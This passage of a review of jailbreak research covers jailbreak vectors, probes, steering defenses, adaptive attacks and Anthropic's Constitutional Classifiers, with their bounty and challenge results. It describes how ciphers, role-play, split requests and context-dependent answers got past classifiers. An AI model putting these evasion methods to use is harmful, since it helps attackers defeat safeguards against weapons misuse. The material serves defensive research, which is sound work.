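where μ is the average for harmful requests in that layer, and α and β control how tightly the formula limits x. The researchers tuned the settings using one kind of GCG attack. On Vicuna 7B, the share of attacks blocked rose from 4% to 100% for another kind of GCG, but only to 76% for PAIR, 58% for a nested-story template and 44% for AutoDAN. Gao and colleagues report an average above 98%, which fits their results for the better-protected Llama 2 but not these. If every attack had the same effect, a defense tuned on one should have carried over more evenly.

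A third line of evidence concerns whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to 20 open models, ten times each. They measured the similarity of two models by how often the same ordinary prompts were close together in both models' activations. Jailbreaks never transferred poorly between very similar models. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, its activations became more similar to the other's and jailbreaks transferred better.

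This suggests that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, not just accidental gaps in safety training. It does not show that different attacks work alike, because the study measured transfer between models rather than between types of attack. The version presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, which suggests that the two types work differently.

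The other evidence is also thinnest for ciphers. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and letter-shift ciphers, and none of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues tested encodes the request. The evidence for a shared effect therefore comes mainly from attacks the model can read without decoding.

### Evidence that attacks differ

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 35 methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. Some developers now use probes in deployed safeguards. When tested on attack methods that were in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

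The researchers then trained new probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods, and tested them on the method left out. On four of the five models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Guessing would score about 50%. On Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no explicit safety training, average accuracy was 74% to 79%.

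The researchers conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt. They tested whether these features affect compliance by shifting the models' activations in the direction that a probe associated with failed jailbreaks. The models complied with 21.0% of plain harmful requests before the change, 15.2% after changes based on a linear probe, and 4.8% after changes based on a small neural network. A single direction therefore probably misses part of what makes models comply.

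This kind of held-out test, which neither WildJailbreak nor RapidResponseBench included, has its own limits. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect. A probe can also lose accuracy on new prompts because its threshold between success and failure is misplaced, even if it ranks the prompts correctly.

### How both could be true

Ball and colleagues compared the same request with and without a jailbreak, so their vectors measure what jailbreaks change. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, by comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A fictional setting and a string of odd tokens could both weaken the refusal signal, in different ways. A probe trained on jailbreaks that use fiction might rely on signs of fiction and fail on the odd tokens, while restoring the refusal signal would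 stop both jailbreaks.

That explanation is incomplete. If all these attacks succeeded because of a weak refusal signal, a probe should be able to recognize an unfamiliar attack by detecting that weakness in the activations. Perhaps the probes learned narrower features because those worked better on the training attacks. Or perhaps the signal also falls in failed jailbreaks, which would fit the finding that the size of the drop does not predict success.

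The experiments with jailbreak vectors are also less direct evidence of a common cause than they appear, because a strong enough push toward refusal should stop a jailbreak however it works. Ball and colleagues even made models refuse harmless questions by adding the harmfulness direction. Their results may show that a model has one main way of refusing, which attacks can get around in several ways.

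This makes it easier for a developer to stop an attack than to know when to intervene. Pushing every prompt toward refusal would counter many jailbreak techniques but also block harmless requests, while pushing only suspected jailbreaks requires a detector that recognizes new ones. *AdaSteer* describes one compromise, which pushes along separate directions for refusal and harmfulness and adjusts the strength of each push to the prompt.

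### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tried to prepare a defense for unfamiliar attacks by simulating their internal effects. Their method searches for many effects, whereas ReFAT simulates only one, the loss of the refusal direction. It trains a small network to adjust the chatbot's activations while the chatbot runs, without changing the chatbot's weights.

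Training alternates between two steps. In one, software starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and looks for directions that would greatly change its later processing. It favors the directions that the current defense handles worst. In the other, the small network learns to move the resulting activations back toward refusal. The network gives each set of activations h a score f(h), which is high for refusals, and the system moves the activations uphill in small steps:

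h ← h + η∇f(h)

Here η is the step size and ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Training makes the score steep around simulated jailbreaks and almost flat around harmless prompts, so the system barely changes the harmless ones.

Across three models and six families of attack, success rates were mostly below 5%. Paper Notes' *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a machine-written summary of the research, gives more detailed figures. On Mistral, the average attack score fell from 59.7 to 5.3. AlphaSteer, an earlier method that learns from examples of jailbreaks, reached 5.9, so the new method was only slightly safer when AlphaSteer had suitable examples. When AlphaSteer was trained on only some families of attack, it scored 1.8 to 8.4 on those and above 30 on the others.

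AlphaSteer failed on unfamiliar attacks, while jailbreak vectors worked broadly. One possible reason is that Ball and colleagues steered the model at every token regardless of the prompt, whereas AlphaSteer is designed to leave harmless prompts alone, which requires distinguishing them from jailbreaks.

The new method wrongly refused 16% to 23% of harmless requests chosen to look borderline, according to Paper Notes. Another strong defense refused 83% of them on Mistral. Even a 16% rate would be a problem for people who often ask about sensitive subjects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not cover the activations that Base64 and other ciphers produce.

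### Tests with adaptive attacks

Yu and colleagues appear to have run GCG and PAIR against the trained models, so these attacks could adjust to each model's behavior. But both were standard attacks that weren't designed to exploit ReFAT. Ball and colleagues reused jailbreaks that had already worked, without adapting them to the defense.

Chen and colleagues also tested their defense against attacks tailored to it. On Mistral, standard attacks scored 7.1 with the defense and 63.3 without it. The score rose to 12.6 when GCG searched for strings against the defended model, and to 15.5 when it also tried to weaken the defense's adjustments. The defense kept most of its effect, although the most targeted attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard ones.

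*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tests SALO, a detector that follows signs of refusal in a model's activations. The attackers had full access to the system, but SALO caught 84.3% of their prompts, and only 7% of attacks obtained harmful content. Prompts that escaped detection had often lost their meaning. For example, one request about manipulating markets had become a nonsensical question about a programming tool. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot hide the refusal signal without destroying the harmful request. But the attackers' search for prompts prioritized evading the detector over getting a harmful answer, so a search that balanced the two might have done better.

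An attacker with the weights can also skip the prompt and change the activations directly. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* reports that a method of this kind raised the rate of harmful answers from 6% to over 70% on 12 hardened models, some designed to resist such changes. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot do this, but they can study its refusals and rewrite their prompts by hand. The automated searches in these experiments provide little evidence about how well a defense would withstand such manual rewriting.

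## Classifiers trained on synthetic data written from content rules

Over about two months in 2024, 183 people tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two guard models, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, checked the prompts and the responses respectively. Nobody got all ten answers, but this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary conversations. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons, and one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

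*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built and tested the system. The researchers had first tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. The classifiers combine two classification schemes. Rules about content determine which training examples count as harmful, and known jailbreak techniques supply different ways of presenting them.

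### Rules about content

The constitution lists, in ordinary language, the subjects that the classifiers should block or allow. The table summarizes the constitution for chemical weapons.

| Subject | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Harmful | Obtaining, producing or weaponizing the most strictly controlled chemicals; evading export controls |
| Other chemistry | Harmless | School experiments, household products, very basic facts about chemical weapons |
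| Other harmful subjects | Harmless | Phishing, counterfeiting, computer viruses |
| Other harmless subjects | Harmless | Gardening advice, essays, business plans |

Phishing counts as harmless here because these classifiers guard only against chemical weapons. Claude's safety training must cover other harms. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers worked best when they started from a model without safety training. They suspect that safety training already gives a model a broader definition of harm, which might lead it to block, for example, any discussion of explosives.

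Some of the harmless rules reuse words from the harmful ones. They allow questions about purifying natural gas and scaling up agriculture, while the harmful rules cover purifying controlled chemicals and scaling up their production. A classifier that relied on the word "purify" would get some of these examples wrong. Similarly, the harmless half of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-form prompts uses the same techniques as the harmful half, so a classifier that relied on technique alone would make mistakes there too.

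Adding examples written from the harmless rules made the classifiers over 40% more robust, even though the comparison version had also trained on a fixed pool of harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues measured robustness at a limited rate of false refusals. Harmless examples teach a classifier what to let through, and one that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without exceeding that limit.

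### Known techniques as a source of variety

Sharma and colleagues generate synthetic data from content rules, so they need no examples of real attacks, whereas Peng and colleagues had a model imitate an observed jailbreak.

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes requests on the subjects in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to each request.
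3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software rewrites the prompts and responses by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreak techniques, or combining several of these changes.

Rewriting an example is supposed to keep its meaning, so its label stays the same. A request for help purifying a nerve agent is still harmful in French or inside a role-play. For the prototype, the researchers also rewrote harmless examples, which should keep the classifier from treating every role-play as an attack.

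Anthropic makes one pattern-level exception to labeling by content. It also trains the classifiers to block any attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, whatever the hidden message is about. The classifiers then don't have to decode every message, but they also block people who use ciphers for fun or for teaching.

The prototype also used automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its weaknesses. The attacking model received descriptions of known techniques, wrote an outline of a conversation, and filled in each stage. The resulting attacks were longer than a single rewritten prompt.

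Many of the attacks that seemed to work had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers refuse too much. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with one from the helpful-only model. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together the two groups generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

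### Checking a response as it appears

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and predicts a verdict as its next token, as Llama Guard does. Users see a response while the chatbot is still writing it, so the output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

Let y be 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let pₜ be the estimate after token t. Training minimizes

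L = λN + Σ ℓ(y, pₜ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The penalty ℓ is −log pₜ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. N measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token of the text, and λ sets how much that counts. Keeping this second task helps prevent the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely.

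Scoring each token separately does not quite match how the system works, because the system cannot reverse a decision to stop a response. Suppose the estimates for a harmless three-token response are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The second estimate exceeds the threshold, so the user never sees the third token, despite its low score. Sharma and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with the highest one so far, giving 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. This raises the total penalty from 2.6 to 4.7, which teaches the classifier to avoid brief false alarms.

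Training on the highest score alone can be unstable because only one token's estimate affects the update. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually shift from separate scores to the running maximum.

A classifier can recognize a harmful response but stop it too late. To test this, Sharma and colleagues cut off each of about 10,000 responses to jailbreaks at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part a user would have seen was already harmful.

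### The first bounty program

Anthropic tested a prototype and an improved system in different ways, and the results for one do not carry over to the other.

| | Prototype | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects blocked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model the classifiers came from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Examples from automated red teaming | Yes | No |
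| Main test | People rewriting prompts by hand | A fixed set of machine-generated attacks |
| Refusals of ordinary conversations | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

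The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Participants may have exaggerated their hours, so the true figure could be lower.

The attacks in this test were adaptive because participants knew how the system was built, saw what it refused, and could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it covered at least half as many key points as a typical answer from the helpful-only model.

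None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm.

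Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they expect a non-expert to need help with nearly every step. But their definition requires a universal jailbreak to work on only the "vast majority" of questions, so some of the nine best reports come close, at least at the lower level of detail.

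The grading makes those nine reports look more dangerous than they probably were. Participants often got high scores by asking vaguer, harmless-sounding questions or getting very long answers that happened to contain many of the key points. On a question about extracting a toxin, one answer scored 8 out of 12 without mentioning the toxin or the plant it comes from. Answers from the helpful-only model averaged 9.2.

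Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. The table shows how many of those prompts got an answer with at least half the usual detail.

| System | Successful prompts |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

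Safety training alone stopped few of these prompts, and the input classifier provided most of the added protection. Even the helpful-only model rarely gave a useful answer, because participants had changed the questions so much to get them past the classifiers. Such changes can therefore give the developer a little protection even when they get a question past the classifiers.

To estimate what partial answers are worth to an attacker, the researchers imagined a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with a full answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on their best participant, they also assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, which averages to a 77% chance of success per step. For a five-step project, the chance of finishing falls from 77% without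 classifiers to 27% with them. For 50 steps, it falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that one failure ends the project. Someone who could repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question would do much better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model only as an illustration.

The 44% refusal rate is a more serious limit on the bounty's results. The researchers had deliberately favored robustness, and a system that refuses nearly half of ordinary conversations can block attacks more easily. The bounty showed that classifiers could withstand skilled attackers for thousands of hours, but not that they could do so while refusing few enough ordinary conversations to be usable in a product.

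### The improved system

To reduce false refusals, Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless rules, used more training data and more kinds of rewriting, and chose new thresholds. They dropped the examples from automated red teaming, because the harmless questions among them were so close to the harmful rules that they confused the classifiers.

Each test attack asked one of ten questions about chemical weapons. Software disguised the questions with ciphers, translations, paraphrases, published jailbreaks and attacks that Anthropic's testers had found, often combining several. The researchers removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from the helpful-only model, so blocking attacks that would have failed anyway did not raise the classifiers' scores.

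Classifiers reduced the success rate of the attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). No single jailbreak got answers to all ten questions.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. If one conversation in 100,000 were a jailbreak about chemical weapons, the classifiers would refuse about 470 extra harmless conversations for each additional attack they stopped. A developer might accept that many refusals to stop jailbreaks about chemical weapons, but not to stop jailbreaks that produce rude jokes.

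The 0.38-point figure also applies only to the chemical weapons rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false refusal rate on ordinary conversations was about 1.74%. That version stopped more of the bounty participants' prompts than the prototype did, but the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic later saw a similar problem with difficult biology questions.

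### How new the held-out attacks were

Some of the test attacks used the same kinds of rewriting as the training data, so Sharma and colleagues set apart 5,681 attempts that relied only on techniques and transformations not used to augment that data. These included entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers.

It is not entirely clear how much of the headline result comes from this set. Sharma and colleagues write that the system refused over 95% of held-out attempts, while Anthropic's summary gives the 4.4% success rate for 10,000 prompts. If the 4.4% figure covers all 10,000, it partly measures resistance to techniques the classifiers were trained on.

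The held-out attacks were also new mainly to the input classifier. The output classifier reads only the response, which may look ordinary even when the prompt is strange. It did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that many of the new disguises made the chatbot write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. This supports the main argument for output filters, that an attacker who changes the technique still needs the harmful information. But it also means the combined result is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the classifiers recognize new kinds of prompt.

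The test was also not fully separate from the system's development. The researchers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks in the jailbreak dataset, within limits on false refusals. Adjusting two numbers could not have made the classifiers memorize particular prompts, so the effect is probably small. Still, a developer cannot tune thresholds this way against attacks that are not yet known.

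The set's 5,681 attempts used a broad range of techniques but disguised only ten questions. If the classifiers happened to recognize those ten subjects well, every disguise would look weaker, and a different ten might have given another result. Difficulty varied by question in the bounty, where the easiest was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four.

### Size, data and variety

Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity without experiments on filters. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five models of different sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of data. At a fixed rate of false refusals, larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as size increased.

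Larger classifiers also wrongly blocked fewer of the difficult chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. A small model may detect that a question concerns toxic chemicals but fail to distinguish research from weapons work. The parity argument was about missed attacks, but a safeguard that is not capable enough can also block harmless requests.

These results support treating parity as a matter of degree rather than a strict requirement. The improved system protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the smaller Haiku. It stopped more attacks than Sonnet did when given written instructions for spotting harm, even with 32 worked examples. Training on suitable data more than made up for the difference in size, and the rule against ciphers probably helped.

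At a fixed model size, training on more data made classifiers considerably more robust, and adding more kinds of rewriting generally helped too. Training on a list of known techniques can therefore help a classifier catch more than those techniques, because a classifier trained on the same forbidden subject in many forms is less likely to rely on any one of them. The researchers varied model size, amount of data and number of rewriting methods separately, so the experiments do not show how much extra variety would make up for a smaller model.

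In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a large model with less compute. They trained input classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. For one classifier, they retrained only the last layer of the large model being protected and reused the rest of its computation. This classifier detected attacks about as well as a separate one that took a quarter as much compute to run as the large model.

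The retrained layer did noticeably worse than fully trained classifiers on examples like its training data, but it matched them on a test set that included unfamiliar disguises. Cunningham and colleagues think building on a larger model helped it generalize. Their test included 2,500 prompts from the first bounty program, but participants had written those against other classifiers, so nobody had tried to adapt an attack to the new ones.

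Anthropic has since had the chatbot assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response, asking Claude to judge whether the conversation was potentially harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessor improves whenever the chatbot does, so it meets the parity requirement automatically. But the assessment comes after the response, so Anthropic uses it to find misuse and improve other classifiers, not to replace them.

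### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question that participants had to get answered before moving to the next. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

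Of the 339 participants who passed the first level, four passed the last, including one team of two, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the final answer and change the prompt substantially for some other questions. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the remaining two winners used several separate jailbreaks.

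Participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. This was less than the estimated time spent in the first bounty program, which produced no universal jailbreak, but the questions, rules and participants were different. The classifiers were also presumably closer to the improved system than to the prototype, which could be stricter because nobody had to use it for ordinary work.

In the automated test, no single disguise got the system to answer all the questions. In the public challenge, people who could watch the system's reactions and try again found a strategy that did.

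Familiar kinds of technique were enough for the successful attackers. Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection among the strategies that worked best. The first two were already well known in 2023, and Anthropic had trained the classifiers on material disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The list covers the whole challenge, so it does not show which strategies the universal jailbreak used. But it suggests that adaptive attackers often succeed with new variants and combinations of old techniques, which a test of wholly new techniques would miss.

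Anthropic points out that two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it would watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain them on any jailbreak it found. However, a determined attacker could take longer than the week the challenge lasted and would have no reason to report a success.

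Three months later, Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4, at first only for biological weapons. It added a middle category to the rules, covering uses that may be legitimate but could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic can also exempt vetted organizations from some of the blocking, which reduces false refusals for researchers without weakening the classifiers for everyone else.

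Testing continued before and after the release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers in the United States and Britain also found a range of vulnerabilities.

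*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers of a later system with separate input and output classifiers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question in at least half the usual detail. The attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one.

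## Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic studied attacks that got past the separate input and output classifiers and concluded that some had worked because the two checks were separate. In January 2026 it published a replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, in which one classifier reads the response together with the prompt. A check that takes much less compute uses the chatbot's activations to select which conversations go to that classifier.

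### What the separate classifiers missed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two weaknesses. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces and spread them through a long, otherwise harmless prompt, or get the chatbot to word its response so that the meaning depended on the prompt.

An innocent example shows why the second weakness matters. "The second one, but let it cool first" could be advice about cakes or about explosives, and only the question tells a reader which. The old system stopped an exchange if

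f(x) > a or g(y) > b

where x is the prompt, y is the response, f and g are the scores from the two classifiers, and a and b are thresholds. If the same response is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, g gives it the same score both times, so the output classifier has to block both or neither. A larger output classifier would have the same problem, because the missing information is in x.

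Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed what the classifier reads. Anthropic could instead have treated these attacks as two new patterns and trained the classifiers on imitations of them, as Peng and colleagues did with their six attacks. The reasoning behind the change resembles a failure-mode account, except that the weakness is in the safeguard rather than the chatbot. With this approach, one repair can cover many disguises, including untried ones, as long as the classifier can interpret them.

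The diagnosis fits split requests less well. The old input classifier received every piece, so a capable enough classifier could have put them together. That failure looks more like a lack of parity, since the chatbot could reassemble the request and the smaller classifier apparently did not. The researchers also note that many disguised responses, such as those in Base64, are readable without the prompt. A better output classifier might have caught those.

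Both kinds of attack tend to make the chatbot's answers worse. The researchers tried two attacks that split the request and disguised the response, though not in a way that depended on the prompt. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. More capable models also lose less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

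### One classifier for both sides

An exchange classifier first classifies the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. It then checks the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the chatbot generates them, and can stop the response at any point.

The researchers gave their existing input classifier responses to read as well as prompts, rather than training a special one. They had fine-tuned the input classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic data.

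Reading the response also helps classifiers catch split requests, because the chatbot often reassembles the pieces as it answers. The result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block, so reading the whole exchange works partly because of an older rule that targets patterns.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell from 1.9 to 0.9 per 100,000 queries.

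With so few vulnerabilities, chance could easily explain the difference. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there, and the expected number was 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

where k runs from 0 to 2. Two equally robust systems would produce a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent, although one participant may have reported several related attacks.

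The systems differed in other ways too. The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4 and the old design protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. A more important difference is that the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku. The new design checks responses with a larger model that also sees the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

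The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Participants found only one attack on it that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail, and finding it took 100 hours. The four such attacks on the old design took an average of 27 hours to find. But a single attack is weak evidence of how long the next one would take.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because it used a Haiku-sized model to read every response. To reduce the compute, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it.

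The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its alarms send exchanges to the second classifier rather than cause refusals. In the researchers' system, it passed on about 10% of traffic. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5. If the second uses 1 unit for each exchange it reads, the first adds 0.33 units to every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total.

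The cascade cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost to a third.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. This makes parity a concern again, because the weakest model in the system determines what the strongest one reads. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, though an attack unlike those might still pass.

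Participants found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this version, almost exactly the same rate as for the single-exchange classifier. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards would. However, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's results therefore depend on who takes part and what tools they have, and may be a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do.

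### Reading the model's own activations

The final version replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's activations. After each token, the probe calculates a score

z = w · ψ + b

where ψ is a list of the activations from every layer, and w and b are numbers learned in training. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The chatbot has to calculate its activations anyway, so the only extra work is one weighted sum. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

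Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons, that paragraph is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe toward a probability of 50% during the shared paragraph, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

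Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training penalty at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the first would get 0.2% of the weight and the second 99.8%. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which suits a system that cannot take back a decision to stop a response. Together, the two changes worked better than the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used for the same purpose.

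The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used for training. It let fewer attacks through than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read activations from every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

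Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, so one could more often compensate for the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which may have inflated the results slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

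### Parity without a large safeguard

A probe does not have to interpret a disguised request by itself, as the parity argument assumed a filter must. If a chatbot has to work out what a request means in order to answer it, its activations probably contain some trace of that meaning, and the probe only has to recognize the trace. A very small safeguard can therefore use the understanding of the strong model it protects. This makes parity more about the information available to a safeguard than about its size.

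Unlike the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues tested, a probe works while the chatbot is writing, so it can stop the response.

The test results fit this account but don't prove it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers, not with probes on weaker chatbots, so they did not measure how much the guarded model's strength contributed. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) provides some indirect support. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the probe at that point. This improved the detection of unfamiliar attacks by up to about four points on a 100-point measure of how well a detector ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. Asking for meaningless labels also helped, but an instruction on an unrelated subject did little. The model apparently represents the relevant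 distinction more clearly when it has to classify the input, which makes the distinction easier for the probe to detect.

An attacker might still be able to hide the trace. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking it into a bad answer. But Ball and colleagues found that many jailbreaks weaken a model's internal signal of harmfulness, which a probe might rely on. Their experiments used older models with weak safeguards and measured the signal at the end of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's probe also reads the response. A signal that is weak at the end of the prompt may become stronger once the model has written half of the answer.

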